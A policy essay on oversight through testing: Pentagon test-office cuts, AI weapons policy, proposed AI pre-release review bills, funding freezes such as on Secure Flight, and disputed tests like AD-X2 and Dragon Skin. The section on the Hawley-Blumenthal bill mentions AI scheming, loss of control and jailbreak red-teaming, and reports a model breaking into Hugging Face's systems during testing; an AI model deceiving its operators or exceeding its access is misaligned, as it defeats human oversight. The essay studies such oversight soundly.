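In his order, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and promised to improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. He made the broader argument in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait two years for a jammer that works against enemy drones are in danger for those two years, and a weapon that works only fairly well may be much better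 than none. But the argument holds only if somebody notices when a weapon does not work at all. If no tester has found the fault, soldiers will find it when they use the weapon, and the acquisition risk will have become an operational risk.

The evidence so far shows a greater risk, but GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. A year is a short time for such a case to emerge. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress responded by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not reported by May 2026.

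Two months later, on 30 July 2026, the Director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual test reports to people with a military access card. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Officials had taken the reports down once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only briefly, and they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

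The Pentagon's concern is real. A single report may reveal only that a radar often breaks down, but 25 of them might show which faults persist and which weapons depend on the same part. But the restriction comes very late to protect the old reports. Any competent foreign intelligence service could have downloaded them years ago, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies of the removed documents online. The restriction would do more to conceal future reports.

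Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who both sit on armed services committees, objected that it was also unlawful. They quoted a provision that requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". The provision concerns what Congress receives, but Military Times reported that the law also requires the office to publish the annual reports online. The two members asked for answers by 26 August.

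Publication matters because the operational testing requirement has no pass mark. If a weapon fails, the main thing that might stop the Pentagon from building it is embarrassment in Congress and the press. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that without the reports Congress would have much less information when deciding how to buy weapons. The committees still receive the reports on individual weapons by law, but most other members, journalists and outside engineers relied on the public ones.

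### Weapons that contain AI

Neither of the two testing laws has a separate rule for AI. A weapon that uses AI to choose targets must go through the operational test if it belongs to a major programme, as it would if a human chose them. The live-fire law fits such weapons less well. Its survivability tests are for systems with features that protect their users, and a drone has nobody on board. Its lethality tests cover missile programmes, but they cover other munitions only if the Pentagon plans to buy more than a million rounds or the programme counts as a major system. A few thousand cheap exploding drones might not require lethality testing unless the Pentagon treats them as missiles.

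Software also makes a required test before full production less useful. Three months after a tank passes, its hardware will be much the same, but the contractor may have retrained the model that recognises targets. The operational-test section does not require a new test after an upgrade. The live-fire section does, but only if the Secretary thinks the upgrade will significantly affect survivability or lethality.

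Pentagon policy fills part of this gap. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, applies to weapons with autonomous functions, including those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic developmental and operational testing. A system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance because of machine learning. Senior officials must also approve many fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) added a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

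The requirement to test again after a change goes further than the statutes and suits AI better, but it is a much weaker form of compulsion. The officials who give the approvals all work for the Pentagon, and the Deputy Secretary can waive their review in cases of urgent military need. A Secretary can also rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The reorganisation of DOT&E abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and the remaining staff have to judge AI weapons as well as everything else they oversee.

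### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two bills would set conditions on the release of commercial models. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would give the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, possibly including the code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

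The department would test for "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use of the system as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as an AI system's behaviour to deceive its designers or operators. The testers would have to use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks they expect in the real world, and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. This requirement is roughly equivalent to testing a vehicle "configured for combat". A developer could not satisfy the programme by showing that the model refuses every dangerous request when nobody tries to jailbreak it.

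Some of the definitions are too broad to be very useful. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which arguably covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Another kind of incident is a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which no laboratory can measure by testing a model before anyone has used it. The department would have to narrow these categories before it could design a test.

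The bill forbids a developer to deploy a model unless it is taking part in the programme and supplying the materials. It does not say that the department must have finished its tests, or that the model must have done well in them. A developer that had joined the programme and handed over its weights could argue that it was free to release the model the next day. The department might reply that taking part includes waiting for the results, and a court would have to decide. The weapons laws avoid this problem by barring production until the test is complete and Congress has the report.

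The sponsors apparently wanted mainly to collect evidence. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs for federal oversight, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, possibly with licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Compulsory participation would help collect this evidence, because a company can currently keep its most worrying model out of the government's tests. A bill to keep dangerous models off the market would also need a standard that models must meet.

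The bill's minimum fine and its computing threshold would also limit its force. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue that broke the law for a whole year would face a minimum fine of a little over 1 percent of that revenue. A judge could impose more, but a company might consider the minimum worth paying to release a very profitable model on time. The threshold is based on the computing used in training, which becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as developers learn to get more from the same amount. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

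In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking the leaders of Congress for a vote. They wrote that industry-led evaluations were "not enough" and cited recent break-ins by groups of AI agents (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Those break-ins illustrate a limit of any release gate, because OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face's systems during a test, not while a customer was using it. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment would not cover a model the company was still testing itself. The duty to take part in the programme could begin earlier, since it extends to developers preparing a training run.

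### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a stricter bill in September 2026 and formally introduced it on 10 November. The Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials to write rules for "covered foundation models". Before releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review once by another 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

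The review would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This list is much shorter than Hawley and Blumenthal's, and testers already know how to test for most of the abilities on it. The review would also have more force than a DOT&E report, because a developer generally could not release the model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations.

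If the government does not finish its review in time, however, the developer may release the model. Without this deadline, an agency could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the review, and an administration that disliked a company could do so on purpose. The deadline also lets a company plan. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

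The same clause makes the restriction on release depend on the NSA's staffing. When Hegseth cut DOT&E, the law still required an operational test and a report before full production of a major weapon, so a slow tester could delay the weapon. Under Gottheimer's bill, a model could be released after 60 days even if the NSA had not finished reviewing it. A future administration could therefore end the reviews without repealing the law, by moving the reviewers to other work. Even without any such intent, the NSA might be unable to examine every model properly if several companies submitted them in the same month.

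Congress could reduce this danger without giving the agency an unlimited veto. It could start the review period only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying. It could also require the NSA to notify Congress of every model that went on sale because the review period expired. One or two notices a year might reflect a busy month, but twenty would indicate that the NSA had stopped reviewing models.

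Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has cleared staff and knows a great deal about cyberattacks, and no developer pays its salaries. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to it as well as alarming. Outsiders would have trouble judging whether that interest had affected a classified review.

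### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee. The Senate sent the Hawley and Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not smother innovation with overly burdensome rules.

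Senate leaders, including Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on government-licensed private assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

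President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests that he would not sign any of these bills. Their sponsors also have little time, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

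## Funding conditions that withhold money until a system is tested

Congress can hold back a system that the government pays for without passing a new regulatory law. It can use a funding condition, which withholds money for a purpose until a stated event, such as a certified test, has occurred. Members can attach the condition to a spending bill that has to pass every year, so it is easier to enact than a bill like Hawley's or Gottheimer's.

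Two kinds of law can include such a condition. An authorisation act sets up or continues a programme and sets rules for it. An appropriations act lets the agency draw money from the Treasury to pay for the programme.

### The parts of a funding condition

In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was building CAPPS II, software to decide which airline passengers needed extra checks. In the Homeland Security appropriations act for fiscal 2004, Congress barred TSA from committing money to deploying CAPPS II "on other than a test basis" until GAO had reported to the appropriations committees that the system met eight requirements. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) reprints the text.

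The clause froze only the money for deployment. TSA could still pay for development and trials, because without money for testing it could never have met the condition. The freeze also covered money from earlier appropriations acts, which TSA could otherwise have used to deploy the system.

A favourable report from GAO would release the money. Congress had given GAO, its own auditor, the power to certify, and TSA could not overrule it. Many funding conditions instead give this power to the head of the department that wants the money.

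The clause set no deadline for TSA, which had little need of one because delay hurt TSA itself. A deadline is more useful for the certifier, which might otherwise put off its decision, and Congress later gave GAO 90 days. The clause also had no waiver. Other conditions often let a secretary release the money by telling Congress that national security requires it. Without a waiver, an agency that urgently needs the system has to ask Congress for a new law.

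Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can face criminal charges under the Antideficiency Act, though such prosecutions are practically unknown. President George W. Bush did not accept that this condition was binding, and wrote in his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) that the executive branch would treat it as "advisory". He cited *Chadha*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can control the executive branch only by passing a law. GAO works for Congress, so on Bush's reading its report could not hold up a programme. He repeated the objection to the next year's version (GovInfo, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), and the White House (2005) did so again the year after. TSA still waited to begin regular operations until GAO thought the system was ready.

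### CAPPS II and Secure Flight

The airlines already used an older system, CAPPS, which compared each reservation with a set of rules and a watch list. TSA estimated that CAPPS sent 15 percent of passengers for extra screening, and expected CAPPS II to send only 1 to 3 percent. Under CAPPS II, passengers would give their name, address, telephone number and date of birth. Commercial data companies would check these details and return a score for how likely the identity was to be genuine. CAPPS II would then search government databases, including intelligence files, and label each passenger an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. Passengers labeled unknown would get extra checks, and those labeled unacceptable would be denied a boarding pass and met by police.

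Two of the eight requirements called for measurements. One was that the underlying databases not produce many false positives, meaning innocent passengers the system flagged. The other was that TSA stress-test the search tools, show that they were accurate, and demonstrate that CAPPS II could predict which passengers might be a threat. The remaining six concerned an appeals process, an internal oversight board, safeguards against abuse, protection from hackers, policies for overseeing the system's use, and privacy. An auditor could check most of those six from documents.

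GAO found in January 2004 that TSA had fully dealt with only one of the eight, the oversight board. TSA had not been able to test the system's accuracy because airlines, worried about privacy, would not hand over passenger data. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, replied that nobody could expect a system still under development to have met every requirement. It also called CAPPS II a "fully integrated, baseline functioning system" that could not advance without passenger data. GAO considered that description misleading because CAPPS II was not yet fully connected to the commercial and government databases and could do only a few things in a simulated environment.

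The condition also affected negotiations with the EU. The European Commission said in December 2003 that the EU could not agree to the use of its citizens' data in CAPPS II until Congress's privacy concerns had clearly been resolved. TSA therefore had to satisfy Congress to get data on many of the foreign passengers it most wanted to screen.

The department cancelled CAPPS II in August 2004. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) attributes this to delays and challenges, so the cancellation cannot be credited to the funding condition alone. TSA replaced CAPPS II with Secure Flight, which would mainly check passengers against the government's consolidated watch list. Congress applied the condition to the new system and added two requirements, one on cost estimates and one on states with unusual transport needs. From fiscal 2006, the Secretary of Homeland Security first had to certify that Secure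 Flight met all ten requirements, and GAO then had 90 days to report (Berrick, *Aviation Security*, 2006).

The counts moved slowly, and then very quickly once TSA wanted to start:

| Date | System | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | CAPPS II | GAO | 1 of 8 met |
| March 2005 | Secure Flight | GAO | 1 of 10 met |
| September 2008 | Secure Flight | Department of Homeland Security | 10 of 10 met |
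| Early January 2009 | Secure Flight | GAO | 5 of 10 not met |
| Late January 2009 | Secure Flight | GAO | 6 met, 3 conditionally met, 1 not met |
| April 2009 | Secure Flight | GAO | 9 met, 1 conditionally met |
| April 2010 | Secure Flight | GAO | 10 of 10 met |

The dispute over the department's certification shows why the second opinion was useful. The law required stress testing, which TSA's own plans defined as pushing the system beyond its specified limits to see where it failed. TSA had done only "limit testing", which checked whether the system could handle the expected peak load. It had also left out 10 of the 14 performance requirements and tested the other four separately, although in real use they would compete for the same computing power. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) concluded that this was not a stress test, and TSA's officials agreed that it did not follow their plans.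 TSA then ran the missing tests. By April, GAO was satisfied that Secure Flight could process more than ten names in four seconds, as required.

Secure Flight's accuracy was harder to settle. The system scores how closely each passenger resembles a record on the watch list, and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 85 to 95 would stop fewer innocent passengers but let more listed ones through. To test accuracy, a contractor made up a list of passengers and a watch list, and Secure Flight missed some of the matches the contractor had identified. The contractor had allowed a wider range of birth dates than TSA did. TSA's intelligence officials reviewed the missed records and decided that they posed no unacceptable risk and that a wider range would flag too many innocent people.

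They may have been right, but the miss rate is secret, and TSA's own staff decided how many misses were too many. The law set no limit that GAO could hold them to. GAO accepted the result and recommended that TSA keep checking the system's accuracy after deployment, which the department agreed to do.

TSA also met one requirement by narrowing what Secure Flight did. The system didn't predict who might be a terrorist, so GAO treated the requirement for accurate predictions as not applicable. In 2005 TSA was still considering using commercial data if tests showed that it improved security, but the system it deployed relied on watch lists. Airlines had to collect each passenger's date of birth, which an earlier TSA test had found would reduce false positives. Passengers whom the system had wrongly matched before could give a number that helped clear them. This was probably better for the public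 than a CAPPS II score that looked accurate but whose errors nobody could trace.

TSA had planned to start CAPPS II with one airline in November 2003. Secure Flight took over its first domestic flights in late January 2009, shortly after GAO (2010) concluded that it was ready for initial operations. In those five years the airlines continued to match names themselves, without the government's larger watch list. But the freeze can't explain most of the delay, because TSA was free to spend money on development throughout. Berrick, who led GAO's reviews, told the Senate in 2006 that TSA had declared the design finished before working out in detail what the system needed to do. TSA had not yet tested the system from end to end.

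### The radiation portal monitors

Lorries and containers entering the United States pass between radiation monitors. The monitors used in the 2000s could detect radiation but not identify its source, so a load of cat litter or ceramic tiles could set them off. Officers then had to inspect the load. The Department of Homeland Security's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office wanted to replace many of these monitors with advanced spectroscopic portals, which measure the energy of the radiation to tell cat litter from uranium. Each new portal cost about $822,000 over its life, compared with about $308,000 for the older type.

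In 2007, Congress barred the department from spending money to buy the new monitors in quantity until the Secretary certified that they provided a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". The clause did not define a significant increase, and GAO had no formal vote on whether the monitors provided one. It could only examine the tests at the request of members of Congress and publish its objections.

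The first objection was that the tests were biased. In September 2007 GAO testified that the office had made practice runs in Nevada with almost all of the materials it would use in the formal test, and then let the contractors adjust their machines to identify them. GAO also said the office had used too little of the harmless radioactive material that could mask a dangerous source at a port. The office denied that the tests were biased.

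GAO next objected to how the office reported another round of tests, known as Phase 3. The office had made only a few runs with each material because the tests were meant to find software faults, but its report also compared the new monitors with the old ones. When one monitor identified a source in half the runs, the report gave its success rate as 50 percent. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* pointed out that, with so few runs, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent.

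GAO credited the department with making the 2008 tests more rigorous, but by then its main criticism was of the standard the new monitors had to meet. The department had written its own criteria for a significant increase, and they required only a marginal improvement in detecting certain nuclear materials usable in weapons. According to GAO, the office had also not finished fine-tuning the older monitors to make them more sensitive. This made the new monitors look better by comparison, and fine-tuning the older ones might have provided some of the same benefit for much less money.

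The new monitors did better when the material was hidden by light shielding, close to the amount in the department's threat guidance. With slightly more or less shielding, the difference was less notable, and a smuggler has no reason to use the amount in the guidance. GAO wanted the office to run computer simulations, which could have shown more about the limits of what the monitors could detect, and to update its cost-benefit analysis with the new results. The office replied that its other tests were enough to demonstrate a significant increase. This was a weak answer, because delays elsewhere in the programme had given it time to run the simulations.

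Trials at working ports also found a fault that no laboratory comparison of sensitivity would have revealed. In July 2009 one of the new monitors shut down without alerting the officer in charge, who would have let cargo through thinking the machine had scanned it.

In May 2010 the Secretary's certification was still pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program* (2010). By then the department had given up its plan to use the monitors for the first scan of every vehicle. It never certified the monitors and abandoned the programme in 2011, after spending more than $200 million.

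### How much the certifier mattered

For Secure Flight, it mattered who had the power to certify. The department and GAO applied the same ten requirements to the same software within four months. The department found that the software met them all, but GAO found five failures. If the Secretary's signature had been enough, TSA could have started without a stress test. GAO could contradict the department because it had a legal right to see the agency's records, and because Congress had ordered it to keep reviewing the programme until all ten requirements were met.

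The portal monitors are a less clear case. The money stayed frozen even though the Secretary alone could certify them. GAO's published objections would have made certification embarrassing, and the port trials gave the department its own reasons to hesitate. Janet Napolitano, who became Secretary in January 2009, also had not launched the programme. A more determined Secretary, or one not facing GAO's reports, might have used the same clause to release the money on the basis of the 2007 tests.

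The wording of the requirement mattered at least as much. "Stress-tested" has a fairly definite meaning among engineers, so TSA's officials had to concede that they had not done it. "Significant increase" let the department choose the size of the improvement and the machine to compare it with. A better clause would have stated how much Congress wanted detection to improve over properly adjusted older monitors, at several levels of shielding.

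In both cases, GAO audited tests that the agency and its contractors had run, and did not run the system itself. The funding condition forced more testing, but the agencies still chose the testers.

### How a freeze fails

A waiver is the most obvious way for an agency to avoid the testing condition, especially if the official who wants the system can sign it. An agency can also use an exemption for systems used "on a test basis", which might cover a pilot programme at forty airports even if it makes passengers miss their flights. Congress can prevent this by limiting the number of people or sites in the trial, or by forbidding the agency to act on the results.

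A freeze can also fail because it comes too late or expires too soon. If Congress had imposed one after the Bradley's live-fire tests, it would have come too late for most of the vehicles. Conditions in appropriations acts usually expire with the act, so Congress had to renew the one on Secure Flight for years. A patient agency with an ally chairing the committee might have waited for it to lapse.

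For AI, the most serious limit is that the leading developers do not need Congress's money to build or sell their models. A funding condition could have kept Fable 5 off government computers but not off the market. Funding conditions work best on systems that only a government buys, such as software that picks targets, screens travellers or decides who gets benefits. Congress can also withhold money to stop an agency from retiring a system, as it did with the Air Force's A-10 attack aircraft.

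### AI in the defence bills for 2026 and 2027

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, many are meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and others order the Pentagon to write standards and policies.

Section 1533, the most relevant to testing, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The team must write a department-wide framework for assessing models, including testing procedures and security requirements. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and brief Congress, and that the team ends by 2030.

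*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, calls the new oversight requirements mandatory. The law does order the Pentagon to follow them, but section 1533 makes no funding conditional on the assessments, so a programme that misses the 2028 date can keep buying and using its model. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose job includes getting the armed forces to use more AI, leads the team.

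The act sets similar requirements for intelligence agencies, whose heads must track the performance of the AI they buy or build, including its safety and accountability, and develop testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. This may produce useful tests, but the agencies will be evaluating their own AI.

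Section 1532 comes closer to a freeze. It excludes AI made by certain companies, such as China's DeepSeek, from defence contracts, with waivers only for research, national security analysis and mission-critical functions (GovWin IQ, *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*). The ban depends on who made the model, so a good test result would not lift it.

The bills for fiscal 2027 go no further on testing. The House version would create a programme to record and fix AI failures across the Pentagon, and a framework for approving and deploying models more quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The failure records could provide evidence that a system needs a test, but only after it has gone wrong. The Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. MeriTalk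 reported that the House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, a week after the Senate failed to begin debate on its own.

Congress still considers bills that would withhold money. Section titles in a Senate bill, S. 4784, as listed by Bill Sponsor, include limits on funds for the Navy's Integrated Combat Systems and on travel by the under secretary for research and engineering. The Senate's defence bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). A travel freeze is useful because it inconveniences the official whose work is late without depriving soldiers of a weapon they need.

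Congress could turn section 1533 into a real funding condition with a short amendment. From 2028, the amendment would bar the Pentagon from spending money on a major AI system, except to test it, until DOT&E reported that people outside the programme had tested the version in use on data its vendor had never seen. A substantial update would require a new report. In an emergency, the Secretary could waive the rule for 90 days after telling Congress why. The next defence appropriations act could include this amendment, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its version of the act in mid-November.

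### What a buyer can demand

A government can also require testing in the contract. The standard federal terms for commercial products have long let the government inspect or test what the vendor delivers. This provision is too vague to be much use for an AI model, since the vendor may run the model on its own computers and change it without telling anyone.

A better contract would give an evaluator chosen by the agency access to the exact version the agency will use, with enough queries to run a proper trial. The vendor would have to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until the agency had tested the new one. The agency could withhold payment until the model passed, and the contract could let the evaluator publish the results. It could also require the vendor to accept testing on hidden data, as White House guidance recommends.

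These terms apply to private companies that a funding condition cannot cover directly. A vendor that fixes a fault for the government will often fix it for its other customers too, because maintaining two versions is expensive. But the terms bind only companies that want the sale, and a company could refuse an intrusive test, just as Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for some purposes. A small agency that spends $200,000 a year on a chatbot has little bargaining power, though many agencies buying under one set of terms would have more.

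The purchasing agency also has to want the test. An official who has promised a minister or governor a new system by spring is unlikely to insist on a test that might end the project, even if the contract allows one. A legislature can remove that choice by making the testing terms compulsory and freezing payment until someone other than the purchasing official confirms that the test took place.

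## Forced comparison tests of systems that officials had rejected

Officials can also be too sceptical. A laboratory or an armed service may reject a system after a poor test or no test, and the maker then seeks help from a senator or a television network to get a new trial. The usual demand is for a comparison test, in which a tester chosen by neither side tests two systems under the same conditions and scores them by the same rules.

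Most official tests measure a system against a standard rather than against another system. If an army requires a vest to stop three bullets, a vest that would fail on the fourth and a vest that would stop six both pass. The army learns that its present vest is good enough, but not whether a rejected one is better. In a comparison test, the second "system" is sometimes just the absence of the first, as when a tester treats half of a group of batteries with a chemical and leaves the other half untreated.

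### The AD-X2 battery additive

A car battery left discharged for a long time develops hard lead sulphate crystals on its plates and becomes difficult to charge. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling a powder, later called AD-X2, that he said would revive such batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. Since 1931 it had answered inquiries with a circular condemning them all. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was mostly magnesium and sodium sulphates, which they already considered useless.

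Ritchie complained to Senator William Knowland in December 1948 that the Bureau was condemning his product "without the benefit of trial". He was right at the time, because the Bureau's policy was to test commercial products only for other government agencies. Its battery chief tried AD-X2 on two batteries the next month, but he kept the test secret and still had not admitted to it in June, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official history. The secrecy was a mistake, because it let Ritchie go on saying that nobody had tested his powder.

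More tests followed, first for the Bureau's own use and then for the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, which suspected false advertising and mail fraud. None showed a benefit. Of the six main military test sites, four had found that AD-X2 did nothing and two had reported that it worked. But the military said that the batteries in one favourable test might have recovered with a slow charge and no powder.

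Ritchie then had his distributors write to Congress, and 28 senators and one representative wrote to the Bureau in the second half of 1951. Allen Astin, its new director, agreed to a public test in 1952 based on Ritchie's procedure. Half the batteries, chosen at random, got AD-X2. Only Astin knew which ones, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favour either group. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people examined the plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The electrical measurements showed no benefit either.

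Astin had written beforehand that he expected Ritchie to accept the result, but Ritchie refused. Ritchie's procedure called for replacing some acid with water whenever the liquid in a battery became too dense. The Bureau objected that AD-X2 raised the density, so the treated batteries might get extra water and the untreated ones none. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher limit and equal treatment for both groups, but nobody had written this down. Ritchie called the change "ruinous". The Bureau had the better scientific argument, but a signed procedure would have made Ritchie's objection much harder to defend.

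At the request of the Senate Small Business Committee's staff, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran its own tests and reported several differences between batteries treated with AD-X2 and untreated ones. The committee published the results in December 1952 with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for Ritchie. Laidler said the results showed beyond reasonable doubt that AD-X2 was valuable, but MIT had not concluded this. It had used very dilute acid, which occurs only in batteries that are nearly flat. The Bureau repeated the work and could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging, and ordinary salts had the same effect. MIT was competent and had no stake in the result, but its experiment did not show whether the powder would help a motorist.

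In March 1953 the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced Astin to resign over the dispute and told senators that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place". Scientists protested, as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to quit, and Weeks kept Astin on while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the battery work. In October the ten-member committee judged the Bureau's testing excellent and its data adequate to support the view that AD-X2 had no merit. It recommended that the Bureau not test AD-X2 further.

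Many senators still found it hard to believe that thousands of paying customers could be wrong. The historian Martin (2025) explains that Ritchie's instructions told customers to clean the battery posts, top up the liquid and charge slowly, all of which can improve a weak battery without any powder. Few customers kept an untreated battery for comparison. The Bureau made that comparison in ordinary service, using six cells from its own power supply that the Academy's committee had asked it to set aside in 1953. After ten and a half years, the three treated cells had on average 3.5 percent of the capacity of the three untreated ones. Six cells are too few to prove that AD-X2 ruins batteries, but the result did not support Ritchie's claims.

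Ritchie nevertheless kept his business. The Post Office dropped its fraud order in August 1953 because it could not prove that he meant to deceive anyone, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956.

### Dragon Skin body armour

American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan wore the Interceptor vest, which holds rigid plates in large pockets. A company called Pinnacle Armor made a flexible alternative, Dragon Skin, out of overlapping ceramic discs. The Army tested it in May 2006 at the request of the House Armed Services Committee and Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, according to *Dragon Skin* (Peel, 2015), a thesis by an official in the Army office responsible for soldiers' equipment.

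Dragon Skin had to pass the same trial as new Interceptor plates. Testers at H.P. White, a private laboratory in Maryland, heated some vests to 71°C and chilled others to −51°C. They soaked vests in diesel, motor oil and salt water, and dropped some. Then they fired armour-piercing bullets at the vests. The Army counted 13 complete penetrations on a first or second shot. Peel reports failures in four of eight subtests, while the U.S. Army's *Interceptor body armor* reports failures in four of eight vests. In extreme temperatures the adhesive failed and discs slid to the bottom of the vest, exposing the wearer's spine and vital organs.

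The Army did not publish these results for a year. On 3 May 2007 NBC News had a German laboratory shoot at both vests, with Philip Coyle, a former Director of DOT&E, as an unpaid observer. The testers mounted each vest on clay and measured the dent in the clay after every shot, because the impact can kill even if the bullet does not get through. The Army's limit was 44 millimetres.

With one type of armour-piercing bullet, Interceptor stopped three shots and failed on the fourth, while Dragon Skin stopped all six. With an incendiary version, Interceptor stopped five shots, though the fifth left too deep a dent, and failed on the sixth. Dragon Skin again stopped all six. Coyle testified that the dents behind Interceptor were on average 56 percent deeper than those behind Dragon Skin in the first comparison and 82 percent deeper in the second (House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Department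 of Defense Body Armor Programs*, 2008).

The German tests came closer to a fair comparison than the Army's, but they left out extreme heat and cold, where Dragon Skin had done worst. The comparison also depended partly on whether Interceptor could stop more than one bullet of the first type, which the Army did not require. The Interceptor vest came from a man the press described as one of its inventors, and Coyle did not know whether it was identical to the Army's. Six shots are also very few. If each shot were independent, a vest that let through 39 percent of bullets would still stop six in a row about one time in 20.

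When members of the House committee confronted Coyle with the Army's data in June 2007, he backed away from his earlier support for Dragon Skin, according to *Dragon Skin Takes a Beating on Hill* (2007). Murray Neal, the head of Pinnacle, conceded that one of the penetrations at ordinary temperature came from a fair shot. He disputed several others because the X-rays showed the bullet still inside the vest, which he counted as a successful stop. The two sides should have agreed on what counted as a penetration before the test began.

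Neal blamed the failures in the heat on a strip of material about an inch wide that had come without adhesive, and said his supplier had fixed the problem. That may have justified testing a new batch, but not buying the vest the Army had just tested. He also disputed the Army's weight comparison, which listed an extra-large Dragon Skin at 47.5 pounds and a large Interceptor at 28. By his figures, the Dragon Skin vest protected 5.45 square feet of the body against rifle fire and Interceptor only 2.88. That would make Dragon Skin slightly lighter per square foot of protection, but a soldier still has to carry the vest's full weight.

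The Army was probably right to reject the 2006 version of Dragon Skin, since soldiers in Iraq could not avoid the heat, but its resistance to a side-by-side test is harder to defend. Brigadier General Mark Brown had told NBC that the Army tests armour to a standard and does not compare vests. Neal, Coyle and the committee's senior Republican, Duncan Hunter, all wanted a new test by a third party, and Coyle said the Senate Armed Services Committee had called for one too. But in August 2007 Dragon Skin lost its approval from the National Institute of Justice, which certifies police armour, because Pinnacle had not shown that the vest would keep its strength throughout its six-year warranty.

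In February 2009 a senior Army official moved all acceptance tests of the Interceptor vest from private laboratories to the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Peel traces the decision to the NBC broadcast and the hearings. The move may have given the Army more control over the quality of the tests, but it did not make them independent of the Army.

### Trophy and Quick Kill

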